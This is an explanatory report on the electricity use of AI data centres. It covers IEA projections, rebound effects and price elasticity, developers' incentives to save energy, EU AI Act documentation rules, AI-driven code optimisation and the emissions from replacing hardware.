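Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than in 2024, according to Spencer and Singh of the IEA. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres, which hold large numbers of GPUs or similar chips, rose by 50 per cent. World electricity demand grew by only 3 per cent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Data centres still account for only about 1.7 per cent of world demand, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts at 28,600 TWh.

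The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or roughly 3 per cent of world demand. In November 2026 it was still warning that their energy demand could double by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Use by AI-focused centres would more than triple to about 465 TWh, which implies that they use around 150 TWh now and would account for about two-thirds of the growth.

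The IEA bases these projections on server shipments because servers are the main users of electricity in a data centre. In its central projection, the Base Case, companies add about 20 gigawatts of AI servers a year by 2030. Equipment supply and grid connections limit faster growth. Transformers take two to three years to arrive, gas turbines take about five years, and a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places.

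The IEA also models a High Efficiency Case, in which demand for AI and other digital services is the same as in the Base Case but companies meet it with less electricity. They choose models no larger than the task needs, keep making models more efficient and possibly move some work from data centres to local devices. Spencer and Singh now expect this case to diverge from the Base Case somewhat later than they did in 2025, because companies are investing heavily and adopting energy-intensive uses such as AI agents. Since the case holds demand fixed, it cannot show whether cheaper AI would lead people to use more of it.

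### More users and heavier tasks

Major AI providers reported three times as many active users over the past year and five times as much revenue. The IEA's figures allow an estimate of how much more work each user asks for. Energy per task has fallen at least tenfold a year, while electricity use at AI-focused centres rose 1.5-fold. If energy per task fell tenfold, the centres must have done 15 times as much work. With three times as many users, each user would have to account for about five times as much work, through more or heavier tasks. The estimate is crude because AI-focused centres also train models and the tenfold fall may not apply to everything they run.

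Some tasks are far heavier than others. Spencer and Singh compare the electricity that GPUs use for several kinds of task:

| Task | Electricity used by the GPUs (watt-hours) |
|---|---|
| Text answer from a model with 70 billion parameters | 0.05 |
| Text answer from a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters | 0.31 |
| Agent task with reasoning, using the 70-billion-parameter model | 50 |

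An AI agent plans a task, carries out several steps and often uses other software. The agent in this comparison calls the model four to six times in sequence and generates many more tokens than a simple answer needs. It uses the same 70-billion-parameter model as the first row, so the thousandfold difference comes entirely from how the application uses the model. Spencer and Singh calculated the agent figure from measurements of simpler tasks and treat it as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

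A few energy-intensive tasks can outweigh a large saving on the rest. If an agent task uses about a thousand times as much energy as a short answer, the average energy per request doubles when one request in a thousand changes from a short answer to an agent task. If about 3 per cent of requests change, the average rises 33-fold, which would cancel a saving as large as the one Google reported for its median Gemini request.

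Ordinary chat uses too little energy to explain the growth. Spencer and Singh calculate that 10 billion text requests a day, four times the number ChatGPT received in mid-2025, would use about 3.6 TWh a year at a generous 1 watt-hour each. That is less than 1 per cent of what data centres use. If all 10 billion were agent tasks at 50 watt-hours each, the GPUs alone would use about 180 TWh a year, more than all AI-focused data centres used in 2025. Agents can also run when nobody is waiting for an answer, so people's screen time does not limit how much work agents do.

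Generating images and video adds to total energy use. A high-resolution image can take ten times as much energy as a short text answer, and a video can take hundreds to thousands of times as much. The companies that publish energy figures per request have not said how they expect to divide new capacity between chat, video, agents and training, so outsiders cannot tell which accounts for most of the growth.

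Companies could limit the increase by using computationally heavy methods only where they add clear value. But Spencer and Singh think competition and users' expectations tend to lead services to run more capable models than their tasks require.

### Spending the savings on larger models

A developer with a more efficient training method can use less energy to train a model as good as last year's, or use the same energy or more to train a better one. Ho and colleagues' study of language models, described earlier, found that developers mostly did the second.

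The yearly rates given earlier show how each choice affects energy use. Each year, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls 2.8-fold, the number of operations per joule rises 1.35-fold, and the compute that developers use for notable models grows fourfold.

| Change over one year | Model as good as last year's | New leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0.36 of the old value | 4 times the old value |
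| Energy per operation | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Energy for the training run | 0.26 | about 3 times |

At these rates, the energy for a leading training run roughly triples each year and rises about 26-fold in three years. The estimate may be too high because it leaves out savings from more efficient buildings and from training methods that use fewer bits per number. The growth in compute may also have slowed, as Epoch AI reported for the year to early 2026. If compute grows by less than 35 per cent a year, better chips alone would reduce the energy per run.

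In 2022, David Patterson and colleagues, mostly at Google, were much more optimistic in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*. They expected total emissions from training to fall by 2030 if the whole field used efficient model designs, chips made for machine learning, efficient cloud data centres and locations with clean electricity. As evidence, they reported that machine learning had stayed below 15 per cent of Google's energy use for three years, even as the company's use of the technology grew.

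Large developers have widely adopted efficient designs, specialised chips and efficient buildings. These practices cut the energy needed for a given result, as the forecast assumed, but developers of leading models have used the savings to run far more compute. If compute kept growing fourfold a year for two years after the forecast, the energy used to train a leading model grew about ninefold.

The forecast could still prove right. It concerns carbon emissions, which can fall while electricity use rises if the electricity becomes cleaner, and its deadline is four years away. There is no public figure for the total energy that the world's developers use for training. The IEA expects data-centre emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, but this covers all the work data centres do, not only training. Spencer and Singh also write that AI now uses more energy for inference than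 for training. Training's share of the total could therefore fall even if the energy used for training does not.

### The rebound effect

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Efficient engines made steam power cheaper, so factories used more of it and people found new uses for it. The rebound effect is the extra use that follows when a task becomes cheaper. When it outweighs the saving, total consumption rises, which economists call the Jevons paradox.

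The size of the rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, written here as s. If a 1 per cent fall in cost raises use by about s per cent, then the number of tasks is proportional to the cost per task raised to the power −s. Suppose that the cost of a task falls in proportion to its energy. Multiplying the number of tasks by the energy per task gives:

**Total energy ∝ (energy per task)^(1 − s)**

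When s is below 1, total energy falls as tasks become more efficient, though by less than the energy per task. When s is above 1, total energy rises. At exactly 1, the extra use cancels the whole saving. For a 33-fold cut in energy per task, the formula gives:

| Elasticity (s) | Growth in the number of tasks | Total energy compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.03 times |
| 0.5 | 5.7-fold | 0.17 times |
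| 1 | 33-fold | the same |
| 1.2 | 66-fold | 2 times |
| 1.5 | 190-fold | 5.7 times |

The formula exaggerates the rebound when a measure, such as a lower power limit on a chip, reduces the electricity bill but little else. If electricity is a tenth of the cost of a task, cutting electricity use 33-fold lowers the total cost by less than 10 per cent. Even with an elasticity of 1.2, the number of tasks would then grow by only about 13 per cent, and nearly all of the energy saving would remain. Batching and smaller models save chip time as well as electricity, so they lower the price more and lead to a larger rebound.

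Bitcoin mining is an example of a complete rebound. Miners compete for a reward by doing calculations that have no other use. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) presents a simple model in which miners spend the entire reward on electricity. A more efficient mining chip would then lead to more calculations and the same electricity bill.

Hull and Sattath consider what would happen if cryptocurrency miners earned the same reward for useful calculations, such as the matrix multiplications that AI models need. The reward would act as a subsidy for useful computing, and the lower price would attract more customers. Electricity use would therefore fall by less than the amount that mining used to waste, or even rise. If the reward is small compared with the market for useful computing, total electricity use rises when the elasticity of demand is above about 1. In one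 of their examples, mining uses a quarter as much electricity as useful computing before the switch, and the elasticity is 3. The switch raises total electricity use by 20 per cent.

### How strongly does use respond to price?

Hull and Sattath found no estimate of the elasticity of demand for matrix multiplication. The closest evidence comes from cloud computing, where customers rent servers. A study of Amazon's early cloud service estimated an elasticity of 1.2 for 2013. Newer estimates are lower, at 0.63 to 0.94 for most groups of virtual machines and about 0.5 in another setting.

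If the lowest of these elasticities applied to AI, a 33-fold saving in energy per task would cut total energy use by 83 per cent. An elasticity of 0.94 would give a cut of 19 per cent, and at 1.2 total energy use would double. Applying any of them to AI is questionable, because a 33-fold fall in cost is far larger than ordinary changes in cloud prices, and people may respond differently once a service becomes cheap enough for new uses.

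Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated an elasticity for language models using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. Several companies often sell the same open model at different prices, so the team could compare how much of it each one sold as prices changed. Comparing sales of the same model is useful because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular, which hides the effect of price. A comparison that ignored differences between models gave an elasticity of 0.55, and the team's preferred comparison gave 1.11.

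The estimate of 1.11 has a standard error of 0.22, so the data are also consistent with a value below 1. The estimate probably overstates how much total use responds to price, because a company that lowers its price attracts customers from its rivals as well as new ones. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper companies automatically. Demirer and colleagues therefore interpret their result as evidence against the Jevons paradox in the short run. They leave open whether the paradox holds in the long run, since companies take time to decide whether and how to use AI, and the use of language models has grown enormously as prices have fallen from year to year.

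The lowest price of a model about as capable as GPT-4 fell roughly 1,000-fold in two years, but the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid per token stayed about the same during 2025. Buyers moved to better models as these became affordable, much as developers do in training. An elasticity based on the price of a token can miss this change. A fall in the price of a given level of ability therefore does not necessarily reduce what people spend, or the energy they use, per token.

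New uses raise a further difficulty, because nobody can measure how demand for a service responded to its price before the service existed. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026), which estimates how AI will change energy use in other industries, therefore counts new demand separately:

**Change in energy = αE × [(1 − η)(1 + ε) − 1] + E_new**

E is the energy an industry uses now, and α is the share of it that AI affects. AI cuts the energy per unit of output by a fraction η, and output then grows by a fraction ε because it is cheaper. E_new is the energy used by services that did not exist before AI.

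Suppose an industry uses 100 TWh and AI affects half of that use. In that half, energy per unit of output falls by 20 per cent and output grows by 10 per cent, so existing activities use 6 TWh less. If AI also leads to new services that use 10 TWh, the industry uses 4 TWh more overall, although the rebound on its existing activities was small. Rebound can be weak where people need only a limited amount of something, such as heating in an office building, however cheap it becomes.

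### When computing grew and its energy use barely did

Data centres' electricity use hardly changed for a long period before its recent growth. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), by Eric Masanet and colleagues, estimates that it rose by only about 6 per cent between 2010 and 2018, to 205 TWh. Over the same period, computing output, measured by the number of compute instances (the physical or virtual servers on which programs run), rose 6.5-fold. Energy per instance fell by about a fifth each year.

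Operators made these savings by buying more efficient servers, running several virtual servers on each physical machine, and moving work from small server rooms to large data centres with better cooling. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) gives similar figures for 2015 to 2022, when data centre workloads rose by 340 per cent and energy use by 20 to 70 per cent.

In the earlier period, energy per instance fell about sixfold while use grew 6.5-fold. If lower costs had caused all of that growth, the rebound formula would give an elasticity just above 1. But some of the growth surely had other causes, such as more people going online, so the elasticity was probably lower. With an elasticity of 0.5, the savings would account for a 2.5-fold growth in use and other causes for a further 2.6-fold. Without the savings, electricity use would then have risen 2.6-fold instead of 6 per cent. This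 calculation assumes that prices fell in proportion to energy per instance, which may not be true.

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that efficiency gains will not hold down energy use. Efficiency reduced costs and emissions in the past because people wanted a limited amount of computing, but reasoning models can use almost any amount of extra computing to look for better answers. The paper also argues that hardware and buildings are approaching their physical limits.

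The first argument fits the recent figures better than the second. Operators cannot repeat some of the old savings, since the best data centres already have a PUE of about 1.1. But AI processors still gain 30 to 40 per cent in operations per joule each year, more than the 25 per cent gain implied by a fall of a fifth in energy per instance. Demand growth has changed more. If the chips in AI-focused data centres became 35 per cent more efficient in 2025 and used 50 per cent more electricity, they did about twice as many operations as the year before. By comparison, the number of compute instances grew by about 26 per cent a year between 2010 and 2018.

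### Did efficiency cause the growth?

Two explanations are consistent with energy use rising as efficiency improves. Efficiency may have made AI so cheap that people used much more of it, or demand may have grown for other reasons while efficiency kept energy use lower than it would otherwise have been. Data on total energy use alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Suppose that energy per task fell 33-fold while total energy use doubled. If the elasticity was 1.2 and demand had no other source of growth, the saving caused the whole increase, and energy use would have stayed the same without it. If the elasticity was 0.5, demand must also have grown 11.5-fold for other reasons, such as better models and new customers. Total energy use would then have risen 11.5-fold without the saving, so the saving prevented most of the increase.

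Some evidence supports the first explanation. *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites Meta's finding that its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains because the gains encouraged "additional novel AI use cases". The company could see which projects its engineers started after computing became cheaper, so this is better evidence than a comparison of worldwide totals, but it does not show how many Meta would have started anyway. Spencer and Singh also attribute part of the growth to the Jevons paradox, since efficiency makes AI cheaper and more accessible, but do not estimate how much.

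Company investment supports the second explanation. Capital spending by five large technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise another 75 per cent in 2026. Companies are building this capacity for AI services they expect to sell over many years, so today's cost per request is only one consideration. The low elasticities in recent cloud studies also suggest that price cuts alone would not produce such rapid growth.

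The two explanations are also harder to separate than the formula implies. Better training methods make a given model cheaper and also let developers build more capable ones. If a more capable model attracts new users at the same price per token, the formula counts their use as growth from other causes, even though more efficient training helped attract them.

Hardware shortages also weaken the link between efficiency and energy use in the short term. Spencer and Singh cite an estimate that the supply of high-bandwidth memory can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year until 2027. If customers want more AI than the available chips can provide, operators have reason to keep every chip busy. A method that halves the energy per request then lets the same chips answer about twice as many requests, and total energy use stays roughly the same. Spencer and Singh expect these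 limits to ease after 2030, when the gap between the IEA's projections also widens. How much demand grows as prices fall could then have a larger effect on how many data centres companies build.

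## What does it take to make energy a design requirement for software?

A software team can treat energy as a requirement only if it measures the energy its programs use and someone gains from reducing that use. Few teams meet either condition. Tuning code by hand pays for itself on large jobs, mainly because it frees expensive machines. Small users can save more by switching on existing optimisations. EU law requires providers of large AI models to document the models' energy use but does not limit it.

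### Why programmers seldom consider energy

Programmers can easily see how long a program takes to run, but usually not how much energy it uses. Weber, Mailach and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Attitudes and Practices Towards Optimizing Software Energy Consumption*, surveyed 134 software developers. Only 45 said that energy use influenced decisions in their projects. The other 89 chose from a list of reasons why it did not:

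| Reason | Developers |
|---|---|
| Managers are not interested | 55 |
| Customers do not ask for it | 46 |
| Energy does not matter for this use | 46 |
| Lack of expertise | 32 |
| Lack of time | 31 |
| Too complex | 16 |

The survey probably overstates interest in energy, because the researchers recruited some respondents through a German green-software association. Earlier surveys found that only 17 or 18 per cent of programmers had considered energy in their work.

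One developer explained the lack of incentive by writing, "I don't pay the bills". Cloud customers have some incentive because, as another developer argued, energy use rises with spending. But a customer who rents a machine by the hour saves money when a program finishes sooner, not when it draws less power for the same time. Weber and colleagues cite tests in which database settings with identical running times differed by up to 25 per cent in energy use, so such a customer would pay the same rent for the most wasteful setting as for the most efficient.

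Even the 45 developers who consider energy seldom measure it directly. Of these, 28 judge it by how busy the processor is and 22 by running time, while 20 measure the whole machine at the plug. Only four check after every code change. Running time can be misleading because a faster program can use more energy, which few of the developers recognised. For example, a program that compares gigabytes of DNA data finishes sooner when the work is spread over many processor cores, but it can use more energy because the cores read memory heavily and have to coordinate.

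### When does a 20 per cent saving pay for itself?

Suppose a week of an engineer's time costs $5,000, electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the engineer can cut a program's energy use by 20 per cent in that week. The saving covers the cost when:

**Electricity bill = cost of the work ÷ share saved = $5,000 ÷ 0.2 = $25,000**

That is 250,000 kilowatt-hours, or what nearly three servers with eight H100 GPUs apiece use in a year at full power. Few programs use that much. A program that keeps one 300-watt server busy all year uses about $260 of electricity, so the engineer's work would save $53 a year and take 95 years to pay for itself.

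The calculation changes if the improvement also shortens the running time by 20 per cent. The table below uses the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for renting a GPU, and 1.3 kilowatts for each GPU with its share of the server:

| Job | Electricity saved | GPU rental saved | Engineer-weeks the rental saving would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU for a year | $230 | $3,500 | 0.7 |
| Eight GPUs for a year | $1,800 | $28,000 | 5.6 |
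| DeepSeek-V3's training run | $72,000 | $1.1 million | 220 |

On these assumptions, electricity is about 6 per cent of the rental price, so the work pays for itself on a job about one-fifteenth the size if it also saves machine time. This is also why companies optimise for speed first and treat energy savings as a side benefit. A method that saves electricity but not time, such as a lower power limit, has to be very cheap to introduce if it is to pay for itself.

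Delay can cost far more than electricity. If a company leaves a cluster of 10,000 GPUs idle for a week while engineers tune the software, it loses $3.4 million at the same rental price. A 20 per cent cut in the electricity bill would take about a year and a half to recover that. In practice engineers can tune one program while the cluster runs another, but a company racing to release a product may not assign them to tuning.

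A shortage of power reverses this incentive. A company that cuts energy per request by 20 per cent can answer 25 per cent more requests on the same supply, so it can grow without waiting years for a new grid connection. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) is an economic analysis of the value of getting power sooner at sites in the continental United States.

### How easy is the easy fix?

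In October 2026 the technology site Tom's Hardware published *Software could be the easiest fix for hyperscalers' AI power squeeze* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies. The headline attributes this view to researchers and adds that data centres' electricity demand could rival Japan's by 2030, which fits the IEA's projection of about 950 TWh.

Christina Delimitrou, a computer scientist at MIT, similarly argues that there is "a lot of bloating, especially on the software side" of these systems, and that removing it would reduce the need for new data centres (quoted in Zewe, 2026, *Using AI to mitigate the growing environmental threat of data centers*).

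Some of the savings are easy in the sense that a user only has to change a few settings. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training*, trained an image classifier on one GPU, an Nvidia RTX A6000, and measured the whole server's electricity with a wattmeter. They compared settings in PyTorch, the free software that most AI researchers use:

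| Setting | Gain in images processed per joule |
|---|---|
| Translate the model into code optimised for the GPU | 8% |
| Round 32-bit numbers before multiplying them | 63% |
| Use 16-bit numbers where possible | 188% |
| Combine 16-bit numbers, compilation and a faster attention method | over 300% |

The best combination used about a quarter of the energy per image, with no new equipment. The researchers measured images processed per joule rather than the energy needed to reach a given accuracy, so the saving would be smaller if lower precision made the model learn more slowly.

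Most people never change default settings, so the people who maintain shared software have a large influence on energy use. Until 2022, PyTorch automatically rounded 32-bit numbers on GPUs that supported it. The developers then turned this off to favour numerical accuracy. With default settings, earlier versions processed about 85 per cent more images per joule than the version that introduced the change. Users who needed less accuracy could turn rounding back on, but only if they knew the option existed.

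Researchers at the University of Waterloo rewrote about 30 lines of the Linux operating system's networking code so that a busy server checks for new data in batches rather than interrupting its other work for each arrival. They estimated energy savings of up to 30 per cent for some data-centre tasks. One of the researchers expected the method to save gigawatt-hours worldwide if operators chose to switch it on, according to Woollacott's *Scientists say they can cut data center energy use*.

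Turning off idle machines needs even less skill. EPFL researchers in Switzerland estimate that idle power makes up about half of what computing equipment draws at 20 per cent utilisation, the level they use as an example for a company that runs its own servers. The obstacle is often organisational, because somebody has to take responsibility for deciding that nobody needs the machine.

### Reporting energy beside accuracy

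Roy Schwartz, Jesse Dodge and colleagues proposed in *Green AI* (2019) that researchers publish the compute behind a result as well as its accuracy. In a sample of papers from three leading conferences, they found that 75 to 90 per cent aimed for better accuracy, and far fewer for better efficiency. They described the cost of a result as:

**Cost ∝ E × D × H**

The compute used to develop a model depends on the compute needed to process one example (E), the number of training examples (D), and the number of experiments with different settings (H). Published figures often leave out H. A team that tries 100 settings at full scale and reports only the compute for the best run has used 100 times what it reports.

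Schwartz and colleagues preferred counting operations to measuring electricity because the count does not depend on a laboratory's machines, which makes results easier to compare. But operation counts are only a rough guide to energy, so researchers need to report both the count and the electricity used.

The proposal has not become standard practice. At the National Academies workshop in late 2024, Dally was still urging the field to judge AI advances by efficiency as well as accuracy. The leading companies seldom disclose their training compute.

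MLPerf Power compares the energy use of machines, roughly as the AI Energy Score compares that of models. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs the MLPerf tests, in which companies compete to train or run the same models fastest. A company that submits power results connects a meter to the whole system during the test, and the model must still reach the required accuracy. By 2024 the project had collected 1,841 measurements from 60 systems. However, submitting power results is optional, so a company with an inefficient machine can report only its speed. The inference tests began including power results in 2021, and the training tests in 2024.

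### Metering every job

Programmers need to know how much energy a particular program uses, whereas a benchmark shows how efficiently a machine runs a standard task. The University of Michigan offers free software that lets companies measure the energy use of their own models on their own hardware. It cannot measure requests to a closed model in another company's data centre (Michigan Engineering, 2026). Mosharaf Chowdhury, who works on these tools, told Michigan Engineering (2026) that Nvidia had validated some of the software internally and that Google had asked his team for feedback on its own measurements.

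Scientific computing centres often have a fixed power budget, so they have a stronger reason to measure energy use. Nvidia's *Connecting Energy Use to Scientific Output with Science per Joule* (2026) recommends dividing a job's output by the energy it uses, which for a climate model gives simulated days per joule. In one test, 72 of Nvidia's newer GPUs simulated about 20 per cent more days per joule than 120 older ones and took nearly the same time. In four simulations of atoms, the gain was 9 to 17 per cent. Nvidia sells both systems, and its figures leave out cooling, setup and loading data.

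Energy metering becomes part of ordinary development when it runs automatically, as it does for ten of the 35 developers who answered Weber and colleagues' question on automation. A team can set an energy budget for a test and reject a code change that exceeds it, as it would reject one that gives wrong answers. Energy readings vary between runs and machines, so the team has to repeat each test on the same hardware and allow for the usual variation. Of the 45 developers whose projects consider energy, 27 fix the cause when energy use rises, but only 11 document it, so the next team may repeat the mistake.

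### Designing models and chips together

Engineers who design the model, the software and the chip together can save energy that they could not save by working on each separately, as with 4-bit arithmetic. At the National Academies workshop, Valerie Taylor of Argonne National Laboratory said that this kind of co-design has so far mostly linked neighbouring fields. She wants materials scientists, chip designers and application experts to work on the same problem from the start.

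DARPA, the US defence research agency, is funding a related effort called ML2P to predict how a machine-learning model will perform on general-purpose computers. Developers could then weigh energy against accuracy before building the model.

The US Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades (EES2) programme covers a wider range of technologies. Companies and laboratories that joined after its launch in 2022 pledged to work towards doubling the energy efficiency of microelectronics every two years for 20 years, a total increase of about a thousandfold. That requires gains of 41 per cent a year, slightly more than AI processors have achieved.

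The EES2 roadmap of 2024 includes algorithms and software as a research area alongside materials, circuits and chip packaging. But a target for microelectronics does not measure all of software's contribution. If programmers halve the number of operations in a task, the task uses about half as much energy, although the chip's operations per joule stay the same. A programme has to measure energy per task to credit software for such savings.

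Other planners have begun to include software. Kucukelbir and Wu's (2025) software chapter in *Sustainable Data Centers Roadmap*, written for an international energy forum, begins with the choice of algorithm.

Vivienne Sze warned at the workshop that more specialised hardware is less flexible, and chip designers usually avoid building a particular model into the circuits because models differ so much. IBM's prototype chip with brain-inspired memory, for example, is extremely energy efficient but can run only small models.

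### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to document each model's "known or estimated energy consumption". Providers that do not know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources they used. They must also record the compute and time used for training. They must give these records to the European Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request, but the Act does not require them to publish the records.

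These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds some detail. Its documentation form has a field for training energy in megawatt-hours. For inference it covers only the number of operations on a benchmark task, which is a poor guide to energy use because batching alone can change energy per request more than tenfold. A regulator with these forms could compare the energy use of training runs better than that of services in daily use.

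The Act also exempts providers of free and open-source models from this documentation, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. An open model trained with as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, would fall below that threshold, so its provider could be exempt.

These rules do not cap a model's energy use or require a provider to choose the more efficient of two designs. The Act's closest provision to a design requirement directs the Commission to request technical standards for energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. Following those standards would be voluntary.

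### Using AI to optimise code

AI can change the break-even calculation by reducing the time engineers spend on optimisation. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program. Automatic tests score each version, and the system makes further changes to the best ones. It only works on problems where a computer can score the solutions, but running time is easy to measure.

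AlphaEvolve sped up one kernel, a small program that does a core calculation on the chip, by 23 per cent. That shortened Gemini's training by about 1 per cent, so the kernel must have taken only about 5 per cent of the training time. Google said such work had previously taken experts weeks and now took days of automated experiments.

The system also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing capacity. Some capacity goes to waste when, for example, a machine runs out of memory while its processors are still free. Google did not publish an energy figure for either result. If energy use scaled with capacity, the saving would be 0.7 per cent of the roughly 30 TWh that Google's data centres used in 2024, or about 0.2 TWh a year. But if Google fills the recovered capacity with new work, it avoids buying more machines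 and its electricity use does not fall.

Researchers have since tested AI systems that rewrite code to save energy. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes LASSI-EE, which rewrites scientific programs for parallel computers. It measures a program's power use as it runs, asks a language model for a version that uses less energy, corrects errors and has another model judge the result. In tests on an A100 GPU in 2025, its developers reported that it improved 17 of 20 benchmark programs, with an average energy saving of 47 per cent on those 17. Another system, POET, rewrites the code that describes a chip's circuits to reduce power, and tests whether each new version behaves the same way as the original.

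The survey also covers studies that compare AI-written and human-written code, but their conclusions depend on the device, the task and how researchers measured energy. As of November 2026, nobody had used language models to set power limits or schedule training and inference jobs to save energy, although these jobs use most of the power in AI clusters.

The search itself uses energy, which reduces the saving. In a hypothetical search, 1,000 agent tasks at 50 watt-hours each use 50 kilowatt-hours, and testing the candidates uses another 100. If the search cuts the program's energy use by 20 per cent, it saves energy overall only after the new version has done work that would have used 750 kilowatt-hours with the old one. A service can easily reach that threshold, but a script that someone runs once is unlikely to.

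Optimising smaller jobs also becomes financially worthwhile. If the search and a human review cost $500 instead of $5,000, a 20 per cent saving in electricity covers that cost on a job that uses 25,000 kilowatt-hours, a tenth of the earlier figure. Reviewers still need to check that the faster program gives the right answers in cases the automatic tests do not cover.

### Tuned code is harder to maintain

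Code written for one processor may run poorly on another, and its complexity makes errors harder to find. López-Rauhut and colleagues found that the 16-bit setting that nearly tripled efficiency on the A6000 roughly doubled the running time on Nvidia GPUs from two older generations, because those chips handle 16-bit numbers badly. Software updates can also reduce efficiency. PyTorch 2.0 processed 25 per cent fewer images per joule than the previous version, but the next release more than recovered the loss.

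Shared libraries reduce the problem for common calculations because a few specialists maintain a version for each chip. A company has to pay to maintain code that only it uses, which raises the break-even point above the one-week figure. Automatic optimisers could repeat the tuning for each new chip if the tests are good.

### Targets can reward the wrong thing

A team that has to meet an energy target may improve the figure without saving energy. PUE can even worsen when better software saves energy. Suppose a data centre's computers use 100 kilowatts and its cooling and power systems use 20, which gives a PUE of 1.2. If better software cuts the computers' use to 80 kilowatts and the overhead falls only to 18, the site uses 98 kilowatts instead of 120, but its PUE worsens to about 1.23. A manager whose bonus depended on PUE would have a reason to oppose the better software.

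Energy per token has a similar weakness, because longer answers can lower it. A team can avoid the worst of these problems by measuring energy per completed task and holding quality fixed, as MLPerf does with its accuracy requirement. The team also needs to track total energy, in case the service has grown. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* recommends reporting the device, meter, task, number of repetitions, measurement boundary and program used for comparison, so that others can check the measurements.

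### Should old machines go?

Replacing a machine to save electricity also causes emissions, because factories have to make the new one. These are its embodied emissions. López-Rauhut and colleagues combined their wattmeter readings with estimates of manufacturing impacts to compare choices for one server over six years. The server starts with a GPU bought in 2019 and processes the same number of images every day from 2021 to 2026. In the low-use case it is busy 30 per cent of the time at first, and in the high-use case 90 per cent. The figures are for Germany:

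| Choice | Emissions with low use (kg CO₂ equivalent) | Emissions with high use (kg CO₂ equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the GPU, update software, switch off when idle | 1,956 | 3,872 |
| The same, but never update PyTorch | 2,409 | 5,232 |
| The same, but leave the server on | 3,213 | 4,490 |
| Replace the GPU once | 1,958 | 3,373 |
| Replace the GPU twice | 2,146 | 3,482 |
| Replace the GPU and the whole server twice | 4,506 | 5,842 |

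Installing one new GPU cut emissions by 13 per cent in the busy server and made no difference in the lightly used one. Updating the software and switching the server off when idle made a larger difference to the lightly used server than any new part. Replacing the whole server was the worst choice at both levels of use, since the other components barely affected efficiency. The manufacturing estimates are accurate only to an order of magnitude, and the calculation leaves out cooling.

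This helps explain why Dally and Sze disagreed about retiring old hardware. When the owner kept the old GPU, manufacturing caused about half of the emissions with low use and about a quarter with high use. Data centres that keep their chips busy all day are closer to the high-use case, and those with large cooling loads gain even more from efficient chips. In a country with clean electricity, such as Sweden, manufacturing causes most of the emissions, so a new chip saves little carbon.

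Carbon is only one of the impacts. In the German case, after adjusting for local scarcity, making the equipment used over a thousand times as much water as generating the electricity to run it. Each new GPU also added to the use of minerals and metals, which no saving in electricity could offset. Software updates have neither impact.

How the owner uses a faster server affects emissions more than the upgrade itself. When López-Rauhut and colleagues assumed that the owner kept the server busy 90 per cent of the time after every upgrade, emissions over the six years were 4.7 tonnes higher in Germany and 8.9 tonnes higher in Poland than with a constant workload. With a constant workload, new GPUs saved at most about 1.2 tonnes in Poland.
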